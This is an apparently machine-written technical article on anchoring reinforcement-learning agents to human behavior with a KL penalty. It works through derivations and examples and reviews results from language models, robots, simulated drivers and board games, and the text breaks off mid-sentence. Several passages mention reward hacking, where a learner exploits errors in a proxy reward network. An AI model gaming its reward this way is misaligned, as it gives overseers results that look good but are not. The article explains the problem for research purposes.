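# Anchoring to human behavior after an agent surpasses its demonstrators

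## What it means to anchor an agent to human behavior

In machine learning, anchoring means training an agent with a reward for good results and a penalty for behaving differently from a fixed model of behavior, usually a model of what people do. Developers have used it on language models, game-playing programs, simulated drivers and robots. It helps most while the agent is less skilled than the people it learned from. Once the agent surpasses them, the penalty still applies whenever it departs from their habits, even when the departure improves its performance.

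Summarization gives an early and fairly clean case. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained language models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. The models first learned to reproduce the posters' own summaries of about 123,000 posts. Hired labelers then compared pairs of summaries, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and the summarizing model was trained to raise that network's score. The labelers preferred the largest model's summaries to the human originals about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. A model trained only to reproduce the posters' summaries won 43% of its comparisons with the originals, while a model a tenth of its size that was also trained on the predicted preferences won 61%.

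The summarizing model is a neural network that acts as a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The Reddit posters were its *demonstrators*. Training a policy to predict what demonstrators did is *behavior cloning*. The practice stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the policy acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to choose actions that scored well. The policy in training is the *learner*. Stiennon and colleagues penalized the learner for drifting away from a frozen copy of the cloned model. That copy is the *anchor*, which papers on language models call the reference policy. The labelers' judgment stands for the *true reward* in this experiment, and the second network's score is a *proxy reward*, an imperfect measure of the true reward.

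The practice stage exists because behavior cloning has a known weakness. Cloning gives probability to every demonstration, including bad ones, and it treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that fold laundry and make espresso, says that an imitating policy performs, at best, as well as its demonstration data.

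### The objective and its solution

The standard objective is the expected reward minus a weighted measure of distance from the anchor:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the situation (a Reddit post), $y$ is the action (a whole summary), $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the learner and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the anchor. The *anchor weight* $\beta$ sets how much a given distance costs in units of reward. The distance is the *KL divergence*, defined for two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ as

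$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[\log P(y)-\log Q(y)\big]$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions match and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Suppose the learner always takes an action that the anchor takes one time in ten. The divergence is then $\log 10$, about 2.3 nats. At an anchor weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 units of reward, so the habit is worthwhile only if it adds more than that to the reward. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ from the score of each summary the learner wrote. On average, this gives the same penalty as summing over all possible summaries, which nobody does in practice.

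This objective has an exact solution. Take the anchor's probability of each action, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by the anchor weight, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is the sum of the unscaled values. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r=\beta(\log\pi^*-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\log Z)$. Putting that back into the objective cancels the anchor and leaves

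$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the learner. The second is never positive and is zero only when the learner equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives this as a lemma and notes that the solution is classical. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) describes the same exponential form in statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and in control theory. It adds that work on language models largely rediscovered this form.

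An example shows the effect of the weight $\beta$. Suppose the anchor chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and B earns one more unit of reward than A. At $\beta=10$, the optimal learner chooses B 11% of the time, barely more than the anchor. At $\beta=1$ it chooses B 23% of the time, and at $\beta=0.1$ more than 99.9% of the time.

In the solution, an action with zero probability under the anchor keeps zero probability, however large its reward. Only the ratio of reward to the anchor weight $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and a weight copied from another project means little without that project's reward scale. Two equally rewarded actions keep the relative odds they had under the anchor, which preserves the demonstrators' preference between them. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) highlight this last property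 in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*.

Robots and drivers act step by step, so for them the exponent usually contains an action's *advantage*, or how much better it turns out than the average action in that situation. Amin and colleagues write the solution this way. Zhang shows that solving each step separately does not in general give the policy that solves the whole sequence, so the two versions are not interchangeable.

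The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion with a flexible enough network, but real runs usually stop earlier. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that a policy typically stays close to its starting point even when the objective contains no penalty, so setting $\beta$ to zero does not by itself remove the demonstrators' influence.

### The two directions of KL divergence

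KL divergence is not symmetric, and papers that claim to "stay close to human behavior" do not all measure it in the same direction. The objective above uses the reverse direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{anchor})$, which averages over what the learner does and is large when the learner does things the anchor would rarely do. The forward direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{anchor}\,\|\,\text{learner})$, averages over what the anchor does and is large when the learner has stopped doing things the anchor would do.

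If demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a learner that always goes left has a reverse divergence of only $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats. Its forward divergence is infinite because it never goes right, which the demonstrators do half the time. If the demonstrators instead always go left and the learner splits evenly, the forward divergence is 0.7 nats and the reverse divergence is infinite.

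Only the reverse penalty gives the exponential solution. With a forward penalty of weight $\lambda$ on a single decision, the optimum is $\lambda\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(c-r(y))$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For actions A and B above, with a weight of 0.1, the forward penalty leaves the inferior action A at about 9%, compared with 0.04% under the reverse penalty. A forward anchor preserves human habits much more strongly, which can be good or bad depending on the habit.

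Researchers use both directions, sometimes for the same task. *SPACeR* (2025) trains simulated drivers with the reverse direction, while *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses the forward one. Behavior cloning is also a forward method, because minimizing the cloning loss is the same as minimizing the forward divergence from the data, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models.

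The experiments do not settle which direction is better. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) finds that a reverse penalty left a language model with a single style of solution while a forward penalty kept several, and likens the forward penalty to constant rehearsal of an "anchor dataset". *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds the reverse direction better for mathematical reasoning in a small model, probably because the forward one kept the model's choices more random than the task needed. The 2025 finding appears to conflict with that of Stiennon and colleagues, who credited their reverse penalty with preventing collapse onto one kind of answer. Both can be true because a reverse penalty preserves more variety than no penalty, at least among equally rewarded answers, but can still preserve less than a forward penalty.

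### Three jobs for one penalty

Developers ask the anchor to do three different things, and a single number $\beta$ controls all of them.

One purpose of anchoring is to supply skill and then preserve it. A robot that starts from random movements may never complete a task and so never receive a reward to learn from. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead started from human teleoperation, with an average of about 115 demonstrations per task. The stronger imitation baseline succeeded in 68% of trials across eight tasks, and reinforcement learning then raised the figure to 100%. On a block-pushing task, the robot completed 20 successful trials in the time that the expert who had recorded the demonstrations needed for 17. RL-100 starts from a cloned policy and limits the size of each update, but it has no explicit penalty for departing from human behavior. The result is therefore good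 evidence for starting from human demonstrations, but weaker evidence for penalizing departures from them.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the variety of a language model's outputs declines continuously without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of this variety but lowers training accuracy. The loss in accuracy depends on the original model, which serves as the anchor, because the penalty stops the probability of a correct step from growing large if the original model gave that step very little probability.

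The anchor is also meant to limit the damage from a wrong reward. Stiennon and colleagues' reward network had learned from particular kinds of summaries, and its scores for very different text were unreliable. The penalty kept the learner's summaries close to the kinds the network had seen. However, it doesn't distinguish departures that exploit an error in the reward network from those that are real improvements. The protection also matters less when the proxy reward is harder to exploit. Lambert observes that a program which checks answers is much less prone to over-optimization than a learned reward network, and gives this as a reason why the penalty now plays a smaller role in training language models. Experiments are needed to determine how much the anchor protects against reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward.

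The anchor's remaining purpose is to keep the agent's behavior compatible with people. Traffic has conventions that a simple reward does not capture, so a simulated driver rewarded only for arriving without a crash may learn a style that works perfectly among copies of itself but badly among humans. Cornelisse and colleagues cloned an anchor from 30 minutes of human driving, froze it, and trained a new policy from scratch on 20 billion simulated steps of driving among copies of itself. This isolated the anchor's role unusually well, because the driving skill came from that practice and the human data entered only through the penalty.

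An agent that has learned everything its demonstrators could teach it may still need the anchor, because its reward is unreliable or because it shares the road with them.

### Two crossovers

"The agent has surpassed humans" and "the anchor is holding the agent back" sound like one event. They are two.

The *performance crossover* is the point at which the learner's results exceed the demonstrators'. Even this needs care about who the demonstrators were. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback*, trained a robot to toss balls and to play a tabletop version of curling. The demonstrations came from people operating the robot remotely, which is awkward, and they were far below the level of people playing the same games themselves. Within eight hours of training the robot had passed the average human player as well. A learner can therefore beat its demonstrators while remaining well short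 of what people can do. (Rollback, like RL-100, has no explicit KL penalty, though the demonstrations stay in its training data.)

The *anchor crossover* is the point at which removing or weakening the anchor would improve the learner's true results. Finding it requires comparing the learner with a version of itself trained with a smaller anchor weight. Comparing the learner with people cannot locate it.

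The formula for the solution implies that if the measured reward were the true reward and training always reached the optimum, lowering $\beta$ could never reduce the reward, whatever the learner's skill. The anchor is useful only because those assumptions fail: learners do not find good behavior unaided, and measured rewards contain errors and leave out things that people care about. The anchor crossover comes when the benefit of compensating for these failures no longer outweighs the lost reward, which need not happen when the agent reaches the demonstrators' level of skill.

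An anchor can make a learner safer even when the learner is already much better than the anchor. In the driving experiment, the anchor was cloned from 30 minutes of data and completed about 37% of its drives without a collision or leaving the road, against traffic replayed from human recordings. The learner penalized for departing from the anchor completed about 97%, as did a learner trained with no anchor. But Cornelisse and colleagues found that the anchor cut collisions for which the learner was at fault from 2.1% to 0.7%.

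The same experiment shows that the answer depends on what counts as the true result. The anchored drivers took an average of 64 steps to finish an episode, compared with 38 without the anchor, and they left the road more often (1.4% of the time compared with 0.6%). Someone who cared only about speed would say the anchor crossover had passed. The recorded cars could not react to the learner, so the collision figures are also a proxy for behavior among real drivers.

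Anchoring can also reduce performance early on. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used a penalty to anchor a small language model to its own initial version, and compared this with a method that rehearses correct solutions found during training. In a domain called PantryPlan, at an anchor weight of 0.3, the anchored model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than the rehearsal method's 80%, with far more varied answers. In a domain called MathIR, it solved only 21% at the same weight, compared with 82% for rehearsal. The initial model was a good anchor in PantryPlan but a poor one in MathIR, regardless of whether the trained model had outperformed any human.

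### What the anchor is a model of

MathIR also illustrates a problem with the evidence as a whole, which uses the word "anchor" for quite different kinds of policies. In the driving work, the anchor is only a model of people. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, it is a language model trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on human summaries, so it reflects both the posters' habits and much that has nothing to do with summarizing. The anchor may also be another trained agent. In Amin and colleagues' work, the reference policy is typically whatever collected the training data. That data at first consists of human demonstrations and later includes an increasing share of the robot's own attempts. Zhang's anchor is a copy of the learner from a few updates earlier.

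The penalty has the same mathematical form in every case, but what it does depends on the anchor. An anchor that moves along with the learner limits how fast the learner changes, but not how far it can eventually get from human behavior. A frozen model of human behavior limits that distance too, as long as the penalty's weight stays above zero. So if training becomes unstable without a penalty toward a recent copy of the learner, that isn't a reason to keep a penalty toward human demonstrations. Similarly, if a language model improves after its developers drop the reference policy, that doesn't show that a simulated driver can do without a human reference policy.

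## How a fixed anchor becomes a ceiling

With the exponential solution, we can calculate how much reward an agent loses because its anchor is frozen. Suppose the agent chooses among three actions. The anchor takes A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. A earns a reward of 0.5, B 0.6 and C 1.0. The anchor's average reward is 0.514, while a policy that always took C would earn 1.0.

To find the optimal learner, multiply each anchor probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale. At an anchor weight of 0.1, the products are $0.90\,e^{5}\approx 133.6$ for A, $0.09\,e^{6}\approx 36.3$ for B and $0.01\,e^{10}\approx 220.3$ for C. They sum to about 390.1, so the learner takes C 56.5% of the time. The same steps give the other rows:

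| Anchor weight β | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (the anchor itself) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.514 |
| 1 | 88.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% | 0.518 |
| 0.2 | 76.9% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 0.565 |
| 0.1 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 56.5% | 0.792 |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 0.997 |

At a weight of 1, the learner outperforms the anchor by only 0.004 and misses 99% of the possible improvement. Reward rises unevenly as the weight falls. Halving the weight from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.227 to the average reward, but halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises the average only to 0.524. A developer who compared only the settings of 1 and 0.5 might therefore conclude that the anchor barely lowers the reward.

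Every learner in the table is optimal for its own penalized objective, so further training at the same penalty weight would not help. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that an algorithm can do very well on the penalized objective and still fall well short on reward alone. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that the learner's reward cannot be improved.

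All of this assumes the reward is correct. If C's score of 1.0 were a grading error, a weight of 0.05 would make the learner take a bad action 99% of the time.

### The threshold for changing a habit

The rescaling constant cancels when we compare two actions, so their relative odds have a simple form:

$$\frac{\pi^*(C)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(C)-r(A)}{\beta}\right)$$

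The learner prefers C when this ratio exceeds one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the condition

$$\beta<\frac{r(C)-r(A)}{\ln\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)\big)}=\frac{0.5}{\ln 90}\approx 0.11$$

The reward gap matters more here than the rarity of the better action. Halving C's probability under the anchor would lower the threshold only from 0.111 to 0.096, while halving its reward advantage over A would halve the threshold. Small refinements of common habits can therefore be harder to learn than rare but large improvements. B is nine times as common as C under the anchor, but its reward is only 0.1 higher than A's, so the learner becomes more likely to choose B than A only at weights below 0.043.

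Equally rewarded actions keep the anchor's relative odds, so their threshold is zero, and no positive weight makes the rarer action the more likely one. This is common when the reward is pass or fail: a clumsy proof that the anchor produces often and an elegant one that it produces rarely both score 1. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of variety in trained language models partly to this property. Their remedy is to raise the reward of the rarer good answer just enough to cancel the anchor's preference. Solving the threshold formula for the reward gap gives the size of this bonus, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the anchor's odds in favor of the more common answer. They report more varied output with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

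With pass/fail rewards, the anchor also holds the learner back most on problems that the anchor itself rarely solves. A result in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) implies that the penalized optimum multiplies the anchor's odds of success by $\exp(1/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. At a weight of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the anchor solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a learner at this optimum solves it 99.6% of the time. If the anchor solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the learner's success rate is 69%, and at once in a million it is 2%. The same weight can therefore be harmless on most of a test set but severely limit the learner on the hardest problems, where it has the most left to gain.

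Matrenok and colleagues show that a different training goal loosens the anchor where it binds most. If the learner earns credit for at least one success in $k$ attempts, the optimum is the same as for ordinary training with a weight of

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

where $p^*$ is the success rate at that optimum. On a problem that the learner almost never solves, the effective weight is about $\beta/k$. On a problem that it nearly always solves, the effective weight becomes very large. They trained two models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, on a standard set of mathematics problems and tested them on a harder 2026 competition. Training with $k$ above 1 usually gave up some accuracy on a single attempt, but did better than ordinary training when each model had many attempts.

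### A bound on the lost reward

The threshold compares two actions. A bound on the total loss needs only the fact that the learner maximizes the penalized objective. Let $\pi_b$ be the policy with the highest reward. The learner must score at least as well as $\pi_b$ after both pay their penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

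The learner's own penalty is never negative, so we can drop it and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\;\le\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The anchor lowers expected reward by at most its weight times the best policy's divergence from the anchor. In the example, the best policy always takes C, and its divergence is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. At a weight of 0.05, the bound is 0.23 and the actual loss is 0.003. At 0.1, the bound is 0.46 and the loss is 0.21. At 1, the bound is 4.6, which is uninformative because no two rewards differ by more than 0.5.

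The bound is loose, but a developer can use it without training anything. The argument holds for any policy in place of $\pi_b$, including one that always gives a particular solution. The developer can therefore take a solution known to be good, perhaps from a specialist, compute its log-probability under the anchor, and multiply the absolute value by $\beta$. If the product is small compared with the differences in reward that matter, the penalty does not rule out a result about as good as that solution, though training may still fail to find one for other reasons.

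For tasks with many steps, a cruder bound replaces the divergence with the number of steps times the logarithm of one over the smallest anchor probability. This bound grows with the length of the task, and fixed anchors are most restrictive on long tasks.

### Long answers

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratios add up. Suppose a better answer has 200 tokens, and the anchor gives each one half the probability of the corresponding token in the usual answer. Although no single token is surprising, the whole answer is less likely by a factor of $2^{200}$, whose natural logarithm is about 139. If the better answer earns one more unit of reward, training favors it over the usual answer only when the anchor's weight is below $1/139$, or about 0.007.

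The change at that threshold is abrupt. At a weight of 0.01, the optimal learner still favors the usual answer by a factor of about $6\times10^{16}$. At 0.005, it favors the better answer by an even larger factor. A developer who tried only 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 would see no sign that the better answer existed.

A bound on divergence also leads to the same limit. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal learner's divergence from the anchor never exceeds $1/\beta$. At a weight of $\beta = 0.01$, the learner can diverge by at most 100 nats on each prompt, but always giving the better answer requires at least 139.

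The example is deliberately harsh, because good answers usually share most of their wording with ordinary ones. If only five of the 200 tokens are unusual, each a hundredth as likely as the usual alternative, the total is 23 nats and the threshold rises to 0.043. A good idea can also be phrased in many ways, and the learner needs only one. So for pass/fail tasks, the relevant quantity is the anchor's total probability of success, which can be far higher than its probability of producing any one correct text.

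Developers may also choose much smaller weights. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of weak regularization. At that weight, one unit of reward offsets 1,000 nats, which is roughly the gap between two 200-token answers when each token in one is about 150 times less likely than its counterpart in the other. The penalty would rarely rule out a good answer, but the learner may still never find one.

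### Actions the anchor never takes

As the anchor's probability for an action approaches zero, so does the largest penalty weight at which the agent can still learn that action. When the probability is exactly zero, the penalty for taking the action is infinite, so no reward is large enough to justify it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the standard theorem assumes this restriction, so its formula gives the best policy only among those that avoid whatever the anchor never does. If the anchor never solves a pass/fail task, the optimal policy is the anchor itself.

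An action can have a probability of exactly zero when the anchor is a table of counted human moves, or when a program blocks the action. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the networks behind language models give every token some probability. In these models, an answer's probability is effectively zero if the answer is so rare that it never appears during training, because the learner then never receives the reward for it, whatever the anchor weight.

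Wu and colleagues measured this limit by giving models the same questions before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question. In six comparisons, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of its successes. One trained model solved 48 questions that the original could not, but failed on 175 that the original could solve. Training could still make rare successes common. On one graph-coloring task, the original model solved none of the problems on the first attempt, while the trained model solved 88%. The original needed 4,096 attempts per problem to reach 90%.

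That result is hard to reconcile with a stronger claim in Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), *SAGE*, that training with the reverse penalty is "fundamentally incapable" of bringing answers from below the limit of detection to above it. The exponential formula also allows such a rise, because a low enough weight raises any answer with a nonzero probability. The obstacle is finding the answer in the first place. Lee and colleagues address it by reshaping the anchor, multiplying its probabilities by a guide function that favors uncertain points in the model's reasoning. They report gains on three mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt and with 256. In the three-action example, making C ten times as likely relative to A would raise the threshold from 0.11 to 0.23, but actions with zero probability would remain at zero.

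The pattern Wu and colleagues found also has causes other than the penalty. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that omits the penalty, and the model still lost more questions than it gained on four of six benchmarks. Supervised training on the same dataset caused no net loss on any of the six. A likely reason is that worked solutions show the model answers it would seldom produce by itself.

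### When the anchor is confidently wrong

The anchor limits how good the learner can become. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that it can also pull the learner well below the anchor's own performance.

Robots choose continuous actions, such as the force at each joint, so a cloned policy usually outputs a Gaussian distribution with a mean action and a variance. In situations that the demonstrators visited, the variance reflects how much their actions differed. In other situations, cloning has no data to set the variance. Rudner and colleagues found that the anchor's variance was lowest in these situations, shrinking to nearly zero, which implies a confidence in the mean action that no data supports.

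For one-dimensional Gaussians, the divergence of a learner with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from an anchor with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose the learner's mean action differs from the anchor's by 0.1. That difference adds 0.5 nats to the penalty when $\sigma_0=0.1$ and 50 nats when $\sigma_0=0.01$. The gradient, which determines the size and direction of each training update, also grows as $1/\sigma_0^2$. In unfamiliar situations, the learner therefore receives very large corrections toward an action that is, in effect, a guess.

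To check that the variance was the cause, Rudner and colleagues built an anchor whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance, then changed only its variance. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalties and gradients grew sharply and the learner's performance stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

Setting a minimum variance for the anchor did not solve the problem. The neural-network anchors in the experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01. This keeps the penalty finite, but it doesn't make the anchor less certain as the learner moves away from the demonstrations, which the learner needs in order to explore. Averaging several networks, another obvious repair, did not fully prevent the collapse either.

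One remedy is to replace the cloned network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases each prediction on its similarity to recorded examples. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and large far from them, so the penalty weakens in situations the demonstrators didn't cover. With 25 demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door, the learner reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps of practice. AWAC, a leading method at the time, needed four times as many steps.

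Rudner and colleagues ran a comparison that separates the effect of the variance from that of better imitation. They gave several anchors the same mean actions, which opened the door in about 80% of attempts, and varied only the method of estimating uncertainty. Learners trained with neural-network estimates never exceeded 20% and later got worse, while the learner trained with the Gaussian process reached nearly 100%. No one could have predicted the failures from the exponential formula, because it describes an optimum that those runs never reached.

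The remedy takes more computing time. With 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. With 1,000 steps, a round took 16 seconds, and on a simulated running task one demonstration of that length worked as well as fifteen. All the tests used simulated bodies and numerical readings of their state, so they provide little evidence about robots that learn from camera images.

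### An anchor made from many people

When the anchor combines many people who make different mistakes, the ceiling is well above the skill of a typical demonstrator.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the moves in human chess games, using only games by players below a given rating. The networks received no reward for winning. Those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when they almost always chose the move with the highest predicted probability. The advantage disappeared when they instead sampled moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities.

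The mechanism resembles a majority vote. Suppose each player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six equally likely blunders. A perfect clone gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 10%. Sampling from the clone produces the right move 40% of the time, the same rate as the players, but always choosing its most probable move produces the right move every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator when all of them contribute equally to every situation. In the chess results, most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote removes occasional blunders.

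If the right move earns a reward of 1 and every blunder earns 0, the optimal learner with an anchor weight of 1 finds the right move 64% of the time, far more often than any of the players. With a weight of 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. In the three-action example, a weight of 1 raised the probability of the best action only from 1% to 1.6%. The ceiling an anchor sets therefore depends much more on how often the anchor takes the best action than on its average performance.

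The voting effect depends on people making different mistakes. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players' moves vary less, and they found less variety in those players' moves in positions that recur often. These positions are mainly openings and endgames, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

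Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with invented facts and simulated experts, which let them control the errors. With 100 experts, each right on only 20% of the facts and wrong at random on the rest, a network was right more than 80% of the time when it gave its most probable answer, but stayed near 20% with ordinary sampling.

A vote can fail when people share misconceptions, as they often do. Abreu and colleagues found that a network could still surpass every expert if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew, because correct answers then dominated each subject. The network could also combine knowledge from different experts. On questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, it scored 34%, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing rule scored 20%.

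These experiments show networks pooling knowledge that the demonstrators already had. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise. Voting also makes a shared bad habit worse. In the three-action example, the anchor chooses the same inferior action 90% of the time, so always taking its most probable action would earn 0.5, slightly less than the 0.514 that the anchor earns by occasionally choosing other actions.

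## Deciding whether the task needs human-like behavior

An anchor's ceiling is a drawback only if the agent would do better by departing from human behavior. That is true of some tasks, but in others an agent that stops acting like people has failed at the task. So before choosing an anchor weight, a developer has to decide whether acting like people is part of success or only helps the agent get started. Some of the best evidence comes from games, because researchers have trained agents for the same game with and without human data.

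### Two players with opposite interests

The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first trained a network to predict human moves from about 30 million expert positions. This network modeled people well. Its first choice matched the human move in 55.7% of new positions, and its top five choices included that move almost 90% of the time (*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, 2017). The designers then improved a copy of the network through *self-play*, in which a program practices against itself, and used the self-play games to train another network to estimate how good a position was (*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The finished program combined these networks with a search through possible continuations, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*,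 2026).

The next year, AlphaGo Zero trained without the human games. It was given only the rules and started from random play. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, and its network learned from the resulting games to predict good moves and the eventual winner. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days, it beat a later version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11, The Independent reported. DeepMind (2017) explained that the new program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

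The matches alone don't establish that, because AlphaGo Zero also merged AlphaGo's separate networks into one. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) discusses a narrower comparison, between a network trained on professional games and one trained by self-play. The self-taught network became stronger after about 20 hours and eventually led by about 500 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 95%. Yet throughout training it was worse at predicting experts' moves. The book treats this as further proof of superhuman strength. Poor prediction isn't proof by itself, since a network that plays at random also predicts badly, but the match results rule out that explanation here. A Go developer who sees agreement with experts fall therefore has no reason, from that fact alone, to hold the agent closer to human play.

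Strong chess programs also don't play like people of any particular level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested versions of Leela, a self-taught chess engine, and found that none matched more than 46% of human moves. One strong version matched 40%, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Ignoring how people play is safe in these games for a theoretical reason. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods approach an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game, a player at that equilibrium does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so an opponent with unfamiliar habits can do no better than one who plays the equilibrium. This guarantee applies to the average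 result, not to how quickly training reaches the equilibrium.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, shows why a developer might still keep a human anchor. It first learned from recorded human games through supervised learning, which according to Packt Hub already gave a policy better than 84% of active players. It then trained by reinforcement learning against a mixture of opponents, and DeepMind (2019) ranked the result above 99.8% of active players. Its designers used a KL penalty toward human play during training, even though AlphaStar surpassed nearly all the people it could have learned from. Bakhtin and colleagues say such penalties have typically served to aid exploration and reduce the practice an agent needs, rather than to help it coordinate with people.

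A StarCraft strategy may pay off only after thousands of correct actions, so a learner that forgets one is unlikely to find it again by chance. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the policy learned to predict human actions either from the game state alone or also from a second variable, which Packt Hub describes as an encoding of the opening moves in human games. This gave the agents a varied set of strategies to keep exploring. The difficulty of finding strategies again is a practical reason for an anchor, and enough computing power could in principle remove it, since self-play can solve any finite game of this type. The final ranking also does not show whether the anchoring penalty was still helping by the end of training.

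### Why self-play can miss human conventions

The guarantee no longer holds when players have to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, because agents that invent a way of talking from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they practiced.

The board game Diplomacy gives a cleaner test, because researchers have studied it with two players and with seven. Players move armies around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. They reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defense, so almost nobody wins without help. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves. DORA, an earlier agent built by several of the same researchers, learned this version by self-play without human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player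 game it did well among copies of itself and poorly with anyone else.

A smaller example shows what goes wrong. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each swerves left or right. Both get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. People choose right 90% of the time. If the other driver chooses right with probability $p$, choosing right earns $2p-1$ more than choosing left, so the exponential solution gives odds of

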